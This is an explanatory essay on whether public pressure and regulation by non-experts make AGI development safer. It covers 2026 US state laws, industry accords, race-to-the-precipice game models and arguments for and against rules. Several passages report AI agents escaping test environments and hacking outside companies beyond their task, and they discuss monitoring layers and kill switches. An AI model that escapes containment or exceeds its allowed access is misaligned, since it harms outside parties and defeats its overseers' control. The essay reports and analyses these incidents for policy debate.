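# Can public opinion and regulation by non-experts make the development of artificial general intelligence safer?

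## Who decides how safely AGI is built, and where the public comes in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in terms of economically valuable work, while other definitions require only a wide range of abilities. The companies best placed to build it are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many people want governments to control what these companies do. Few voters, legislators or officials know how a model is made, and people disagree about whether involving them makes a severe accident more or less likely.

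### Terms

The American state laws that come closest to governing AGI apply to "frontier models" and do not use the term AGI. New York defines these as broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This kind of limit, called a compute threshold, is a proxy rule, meaning that it regulates something easy to measure instead of the danger itself. A company can count operations before a model exists, but it learns what the model can do only afterwards. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An American official who now writes "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, whereas researchers mostly use "superintelligence"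 for AI far beyond human ability.

In judging rules on AGI, safety means a low chance that building or running it causes severe, large-scale harm. New York's law, according to Wiley, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Unfair hiring software and lost jobs also matter, but this meaning of safety doesn't cover them.

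Non-expert regulation means binding decisions about AI made by people without technical training in it, such as legislators, generalist officials, judges, voters or lay board members. It covers three situations that go wrong in different ways, though people often argue about it as if it were one thing.

Legislators rarely have training in the subjects they legislate on, such as aviation and banking, so they consult people who do. When they make a mistake, such as setting a threshold too high or too low, it stays in the statute until they amend it.

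An agency without technical staff can fail even under a good law. Its officials cannot tell whether a developer's risk assessment is thorough, so they ask the developer to explain it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often begins with this dependence.

A lay member is someone appointed to a decision-making body because they do not belong to the profession it governs. Half the members of Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, are not doctors. They are there because a profession that judges its own members may be too lenient, and nobody expects them to check a dosage. Lay members can serve beside specialists who know how to read a test, so an understaffed agency's misreading of one is not evidence against appointing them. Nor does a good record for lay members excuse the agency's mistake.

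### What happens without a rule

Without government rules on how safely AGI is built, specialists inside companies decide what to test, how long to test it and which results would stop a release, and they do so under commercial competition. Any proposed rule has to be compared with this arrangement, not with decisions by a panel of disinterested scientists, since no such panel will exist unless somebody creates one.

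The specialists know the models best, see the test results first, and can change a procedure in an afternoon, but they don't make the final decisions in their own companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is one case at one company, known through journalists, and it doesn't show how often warnings are ignored, but it makes it hard to describe the present arrangement simply as "letting the experts decide".

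Financial incentives work both for and against safety. Basu notes that in a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Meanwhile, OpenAI reportedly sought at least $30 billion in private funding.

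Since September 2026 the arrangement has had a written form. Six companies, the five named above and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) during training and use;
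- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start". A critic of regulation can fairly cite the four layers as safety work done without any statute, but the accord sets no consequence for a company that skips one of them.

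### How opinion reaches a developer

Elections are the most familiar way for the public to influence AI policy, but they work slowly. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, then signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. Elections also convey little detail about what voters want, and people don't necessarily vote on the opinions about AI that they give in polls. AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign of November 2026, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), though the result, Democratic control of both chambers of Congress from January, may change federal AI policy.

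Agencies fill in what statutes leave open. The RAISE Act lets a new state office write regulations, possibly including further reporting duties, so some of what the law will require in 2028 depends on unelected officials.

A state's attorney general can take a developer to court for breaking a statute. An injured person can sue under older law such as negligence, where a jury of lay people may decide whether the company took reasonable care. Wiley notes that the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue under the Act itself. Judges also decide whether a state's law survives a challenge from the federal government.

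Training a large model takes a large data centre, which needs land, power and official consent. This gives neighbours and local politicians influence over an industry they could not otherwise affect. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that in July 2026 Governor Hochul ordered a year-long moratorium on building large data centres in New York. A moratorium limits how much computing a company can install in one state, but the company may build elsewhere, and the moratorium does not affect how carefully the company tests the models it trains.

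Customers, employees and investors put more direct pressure on a company than the public does. A hospital or bank can refuse to buy a model or make test results a condition of the contract. But customers' interests cover only part of the danger, since a severe accident would also hurt people who never bought anything. Employees matter because they know things the public does not. According to Spangler, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. An official might learn more from one such report than from a year of published documents.

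Investors respond to what they expect governments to do. There was a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms, which Klaassen, Klonick and Smith interpret as a reaction to the new Congress. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next model, but managers might as easily respond by cutting safety testing as by adding to it.

### Who holds authority in December 2026

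The US federal government has the widest reach but has chosen to use little of it. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, though there are dozens of AI bills in Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies may decline, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

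The June order is mostly about computer security. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out that the order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that had been testing models for safety. The administration finished its testing framework in August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge what the tests covered. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has defended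 the administration's general preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The federal government has been firmer with the states. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The aim is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California is the hardest hit because it has enacted the most AI regulations of any state since 2016. But an executive order binds federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal state laws; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President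 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States have meanwhile continued to regulate AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026, according to Alston Privacy. It shares most of its wording with the RAISE Act. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them in a model. The laws differ mainly in timing and in who receives the reports, as a comparison of Wiley with the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows.

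| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| "Large" developer | over $500 million annual revenue | over $500 million annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may be about to die | 24 hours | 24 hours |
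| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This means a company writes much of the standard that the state enforces against it. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A similar escape that hurt nobody and involved no deception would probably not trigger the 72-hour reporting duty.

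New York's new office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General James announced a unit, still being staffed, to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could restrict computing power. Illinois has a law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

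California is moving the same way. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the order, he asks experts to consider independent audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, but does not yet require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the next steps towards mandatory standards. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

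The European Union has the strongest formal powers over frontier developers in the West. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither California's law nor New York's allows.

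The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with its own researchers, tests models by agreement with the companies. China requires developers to file generative AI services with its internet regulator and to pass a security assessment before opening many of them to the public. These rules date from 2023, are largely about content, and do not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. New York, by contrast, will require large developers to submit a summary every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

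### Cost and safety are separate counts

The burden a rule places on companies does not show whether the rule works, though much argument about these laws treats it as evidence one way or the other. Suppose a rule makes a developer wait two months while an independent evaluator, an outside body the developer does not control, tries to extract weapon instructions from a new model. The company loses sales and its customers lose time, but if the evaluator finds a flaw the company had missed, an accident becomes less likely. Now suppose a rule requires only a certificate that any firm can fill in within an hour. This burdens companies very little, but it can create false assurance, the belief that a system is safe because it meets a rule that does not test for the danger. If officials and customers then relax their own checks, an accident becomes more likely.

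The cost of complying with a rule could make AGI less safe if it slows a careful developer and lets a careless one build AGI first. Spangler reports a related worry from Trump, who has warned that excessive regulation would be a boon to China. The rule would reduce safety this way only if the delay were long enough to change who finishes first and the rival really were more careless. Both are questions of fact that can't be settled by knowing how much compliance costs.

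There are three positions in the debate. The first is that outside pressure helps, because companies racing for the same market will risk other people's lives until voters and laws make them stop. The second is that uninformed rules do harm, because people who do not understand the technology will regulate the wrong things and mistake compliance for safety. The third is that the public and its representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable, while technical specialists write the rules and run the tests.

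## The case that public pressure and outside rules make AGI safer

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, proposed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear machines able to wipe out humanity try to stop anyone building them, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous", as an alternative to building a safe one first. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, cites a Monmouth University poll in which a majority of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who know more about AI tend to want tighter safeguards. If that holds up, ignorance alone doesn't explain the demand for rules.

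In 2026 some of the people who build the models also began asking for government help. On July 28, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces the next AI.

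Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for starting early because companies and governments that have prepared nothing will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

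### Who pays for an accident

A severe accident would hurt people who never bought the product, worked for the developer or owned its shares. Economists call harm to such people an externality, and a company has little financial reason to prevent it.

Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $2 billion and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, of which the developer would pay $100 billion before running out of money. The precaution is worth one percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, to the developer, so the developer would lose money by taking it, even though it is worth $10 billion to society as a whole. Even if the company's experts understand the danger and report it honestly, the company still has a financial reason to skip the precaution.

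On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but if it came true, the people whose computers the agents took over would have had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

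Lawsuits can push some of the cost back onto the developer. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this liability in place, so that a company that complied with the law can still be made to pay for its carelessness. He also thinks liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. One reason liability is not enough is that a court can't collect more than a company owns, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Past a certain point, the prospect of greater damage doesn't make the company willing to spend more on prevention. A rule that applies before an accident doesn't depend on the company being able to pay for the damage.

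An accident that killed everybody would also kill AGI developers and their families, and this must make some of them more careful. But a manager who risks his own life for an enormous gain has considered the danger to only one of the eight billion people who could die.

### Competition and caution

A developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Axios compared the companies' position in July 2026 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. Two mathematical models show when this happens and what a rule could change.

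Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the earlier model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. If the winner's precaution is x, a disaster follows with probability 1 − x. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

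When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d, the rival can overtake a leader that chooses precaution x by choosing slightly less than x − d. It then scores about x − d. If it stays behind, it scores (1 − e)x, where e is how much it minds losing relative to disaster. Overtaking is better for the rival whenever x is greater than d/e, so the leader can't take more precaution than d/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and a rival that minds losing as much as disaster (e = 1), the leader takes a precaution of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the rival minds losing half as much, the leader can raise its precaution to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

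If e is 1 again and a rule bars both teams from setting their precaution below 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.7 and still win, because the rival can't go below the minimum. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. The leader wins with or without the rule, which is one reason a company at the front might welcome a rule that its competitors have to follow too. This assumes that the rule enforces real precaution and that both teams are subject to it.

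### When everyone gains from safety and nobody chooses it

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour earns the most. In their basic model, two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer that skips safety moves s times as fast as a careful one, where s is more than 1. It also has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned, a risk that careful developers don't face.

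Developers also earn some income at each step, and careful ones pay a little for their precautions. When the prize is large and can be won soon, both amounts are too small to matter, and four numbers are enough to describe the average earnings over the race. Each number is a multiple of what two careful developers each earn when they tie and split the prize.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips safety |
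|---|---|---|
| A careful developer earns | 1 | about 0 |
| A developer that skips safety earns | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

A developer that skips safety while its rival is careful wins the whole prize instead of half, hence the factor of 2. It wins s times sooner but keeps the prize only if no disaster occurs, which has probability 1 − p. If both skip safety, they tie again.

Developers as a group do better being careful when 1 is greater than s(1 − p). Rearranged, this is p > 1 − 1/s.

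In a large population of imitators, carefulness tends to spread if it has the higher expected payoff for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or not. Such a developer compares the sums of the two rows. Being careful is better if 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or 3s(1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold and the earlier one match the two boundaries in Han and colleagues' paper. Between them is what they call the dilemma zone, where every developer would gain if all were careful but competition selects for skipping safety.

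If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the lower boundary is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33, and the upper is 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78. At p = 0.6, two careful developers earn 1 each. If one drops its precautions, it earns 1.2 and the other earns almost nothing. If both drop them, each earns 0.6. When Han and colleagues simulated a hundred developers, the ones that always skip safety came to dominate at p = 0.6, and the careful ones came to dominate at p = 0.9. Adding developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move did not shift the boundaries.

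The kind of rule needed depends on where in the zone the race is. When p is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 in this example, a developer gains by cheating even if it knows its rival is careful, so stopping it will take a penalty. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would rather be careful as long as its rival is, and cheats only because it can't be sure the rival will be. In that range, inspections that show each company the others are following the rule may be enough.

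More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips safety and wins.

Small penalties don't deter unsafe development when the prize is close. In the model, an unsafe developer may be caught and lose its income for that step. The chance of being caught doesn't affect either boundary, because the prize is worth more than the lost income. Han and colleagues found the same when the offender also loses its income at every later step. By the same reasoning, New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation would hardly matter to a company that expects to be worth $2 trillion.

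A regulator that can halt a training run can prevent an unsafe developer from winning the prize. If it stops unsafe developers with probability q, their expected winnings shrink by a factor of 1 − q. At p = 0.6 and s = 1.5, being careful becomes the better bet once q passes about 0.44, so a regulator that stops only half of unsafe developers can still change what companies do.

### Harm to whom?

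Han and colleagues also concluded that regulation can do harm, a finding critics of AI rules could reasonably cite. Below the dilemma zone, developers as a group earn more by skipping safety. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.2, each earns 1.2 when all skip it and 1 when all are careful, so a rule that makes them all careful cuts each developer's earnings by a sixth. If the prize is a long way off, developers can even be more careful than is best for their joint earnings, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging risk.

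The harm here is the developers' average loss of earnings. In the example, the rule removes a 20% chance of disaster, but it counts as harmful because the developers would rather take that chance and finish early. If safety means a low chance of severe harm, the rule improves safety but delays development.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer, though the public has a great deal to lose. Han and colleagues did test a version in which a disaster also damages the other competitor. When the prize was close, the boundaries didn't move, because a careful developer that is losing the race has almost nothing left to lose.

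Suppose a disaster costs people outside the race h times the value of the prize. If we count their loss along with the developers' earnings, society does better with careful developers when 1 is greater than s(1 − p) − sph. The loss is multiplied by s because it too comes sooner in a faster race. This rearranges to p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). If outsiders would lose ten times the value of the prize, the lower boundary drops from 0.33 to 0.03. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, since nothing has changed for the developers. Competition now works against the common good when the chance of disaster is between 3% and 78%.

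Outsiders would also gain from AGI that works, for example through new medicines, and a fair calculation has to include this. If their gain is g times the prize, the h in the formula becomes h/(1 + g). If outsiders stand to lose ten times the prize and gain four times the prize, the lower boundary is 0.11. Delay then postpones these benefits for the public, but precaution is still worthwhile at much lower levels of risk than those at which developers would choose it for themselves.

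When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers gain from a rule that binds them all, so it makes sense for their executives to ask for one. When the chance is between 3% and 33%, the developers all prefer to race. None of them wants an agreement, so the demand for precaution has to come from outside the industry.

If the chance of disaster is above 78%, the developers should stop of their own accord. Grace made a similar point in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), arguing that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. A company that believed this would see no point in racing. But companies act on their own estimates of the risk, so one that puts the chance of disaster at 50% when it is really 90% will keep going. That company may benefit if an outsider makes it look for better evidence.

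Nobody has measured s or p for AGI, so a government can't use the models to work out where the real race lies. The models are also highly simplified. Han and colleagues assume that developers are either fully careful or fully careless, and that the careful ones face no risk, which no real developer can guarantee. They also note that AGI may require solving several problems on different timescales, while their model has a single race. The models are useful because they show that competition can make every company less careful than it would like to be, even if its managers are sensible. How often this happens with AGI is still unknown.

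### What Amodei wants governments to require

In September 2026 Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. On November 30 he turned this into an outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

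- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
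- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way to do this is to make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Government would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

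States could go further than the federal law in most areas. Amodei still opposes halting development, because he thinks a halt is infeasible and would probably let authoritarian countries build AI first. Lifland and colleagues respond to the worry about China by arguing that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy or steal.

If Han and colleagues' model is roughly right, the power to block internal training matters most, because it can take away the prize. California and New York, by contrast, rely mainly on publication, reporting and fines. The evaluators could also help by reassuring each company that its rivals are being careful, an assurance that developers in the upper part of the dilemma zone lack.

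Amodei still supports voluntary action. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to set the example, which makes its rivals race faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Stanton reports that Amodei also concedes that good examples have limits, because a single company that doesn't follow them can endanger the public even if most of the others operate safely.

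Anthropic has applied part of the plan to itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it in research to improve later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. The wait may grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland belongs to. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new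 one. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, the waiting period would delay superintelligence by much less than that, though the fifth element of his plan might add more time if somebody works out how to do it.

Nobody has yet designed a workable binding limit on the speed of AI development. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control that speed before long and complains that "no one knows what that means". He wants people to work out methods and means of enforcement now, because otherwise policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. This is a gap in the case for outside rules, since the argument from competition gives good reason to want a binding limit but doesn't show how to make one work.

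### Experts with something to gain

Amodei published his outline eleven days after Anthropic's stock market launch, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) dates to November 19. The people who know most about frontier models generally work for companies whose value depends on releasing them, and many own shares. Even honest employees can misjudge a model's safety, because they have a large financial incentive to read ambiguous test results as good news.

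Who chooses to work at AGI companies may matter as much as the money. Researchers who think AGI is too dangerous to build are less likely to join these companies and more likely to leave, so the experts who remain will be more optimistic than experts in general. If several companies each judge the danger separately, the one that underestimates it most will go ahead first, and the public's safety could depend on that company's estimate.

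Calls for regulation from insiders are harder to interpret. When more than a thousand employees ask for tools to slow down their own industry, they appear to be speaking against their financial interest, which makes them more believable. But a warning can also be good advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown days after filing to go public in June 2026. Critics accuse the company of "doom marketing", promoting its products by calling them dangerously good. Others suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

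These suspicions are a reason to trust Anthropic less, but they apply equally when a company claims that its model is safe. Either way, the public needs experts who don't work for developers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have AI expertise "not owned by AI companies". He also expects that companies would behave differently if they had to disclose errors and what their AI does without instructions.

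### Asking for evidence

Voters and legislators can require safety tests for frontier models even though they can't design the tests themselves. Congress required drug companies to prove that their medicines work before selling them, and its members didn't have to run the trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the same comparison with aircraft and calls for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

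At present, a developer may usually release an AI model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and hardly anyone outside the company has the access needed to show that. If the developer had to make the case that the model is safe, missing evidence would count against release, and the company would have a commercial reason to gather it.

Many useful questions require no technical training. A legislator can ask what a company tested, which result would have stopped the release, who checked the work and whether the company kept last year's promises. If officials had had the right to ask, even one who knew nothing about machine learning could have requested the safety warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed, and the replies to them.

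The official would still need help judging the answers. Anthropic's own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers publish regular reports on the risks they pose and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Developers would then choose who examines them, unless the law is strict about who qualifies. Amodei's November outline goes further by having the government do the testing or license those who do. His idea of evaluators inside the company comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. A supervisor who attends ordinary meetings can hear about a problem before anyone decides how to describe it in a report.

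The comparison with medicines is weakest on testing. Drug regulators have an accepted method of comparing patients who receive a medicine with patients who don't, but researchers have no equivalent test that can show that an AGI will not evade human control. A strict demand for proof would therefore keep AGI from being built or released until someone invents one. That outcome is consistent with Grace's argument for holding back as long as the danger is unclear. Amodei wants development to continue while researchers study current models for ways to make the next ones safer, so under his plan officials would have to decide how much evidence short of proof is enough.

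## The case that rules made without technical knowledge make AGI less safe

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues against the government control that people who fear AGI usually want. He accepts that competition may push companies to develop AI too fast, but he expects governments to make its most dangerous uses worse while holding back the benefits.

Many critics of regulation object to the harm caused by delay, whereas Tabarrok claims that rules can make an AI catastrophe itself more likely. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, warns that a rule can prevent a specific harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation enough. The harm from delay can include deaths from disease. Matthew Barnett, commenting under Tabarrok's post, noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. He reasoned that, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today,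 a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a pause around the arrival of AGI would lower it by ten points or more.

### The argument before large models

In 2000 Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist at Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technologies that lead to machines with general human intelligence. He suggested that scientists take an oath not to work on them. McGinnis (2010) replied in *Accelerating AI* that many scientists would refuse the oath, governments would not let their own researchers keep it, and nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

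McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought a treaty would fail too. Building a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant, which inspectors have some hope of finding, but he believed people could do AI research in a garage. He concluded that regulating the research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth". He repeated the point in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies, because researchers there face less criticism.

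He wanted the US government to pay for safe AI instead. Officials did not know enough to list what a safe system must do, or even define one clearly enough to offer a prize for building it. But they could fund panels of computer and cognitive scientists to choose promising projects, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. He also thought the danger was manageable because programmers could make an indifferent machine take account of human values. Sixteen years later, developers still can't do this reliably.

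The few people who studied AGI at the time disagreed about regulation. Some ranked it among the most promising medium-term responses, though they acknowledged their uncertainty. The Singularity Institute, a small group that wanted to build "friendly AI", thought relinquishing AGI was infeasible and, as McGinnis read it, preferred that government stay out. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky now argues that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a moratorium.

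### Work that moves elsewhere

Machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's remark in *AI pause will likely backfire* as a warning of where a pause could lead. She was responding to calls to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. She assumed that the United States and some allies might pause but that other countries would not, because each would gain so much by refusing or cheating.

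In her account, some developers inside the pausing countries would continue illegally by renting computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home, and foreign governments would court investment while they had the chance. *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause holds them back more than their less careful competitors.

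A rule that makes a careful developer safer can still raise the overall risk of an accident if the delay it causes makes a careless rival much more likely to build AGI first. Suppose the careful developer has an 80% chance of finishing first, with a 10% chance of an accident if it does. The rival has the other 20%, with a 30% chance of an accident. The overall risk is 14%. A rule then halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but doesn't reach the rival. If the delay cuts the careful developer's chance of finishing first to 70%, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. If the delay cuts it to 60%, the overall risk rises to 15%. The rule increases the overall risk if that chance falls below 64%. If the rival were as careful as the first developer was before the rule, the delay could not raise the overall risk above its starting level.

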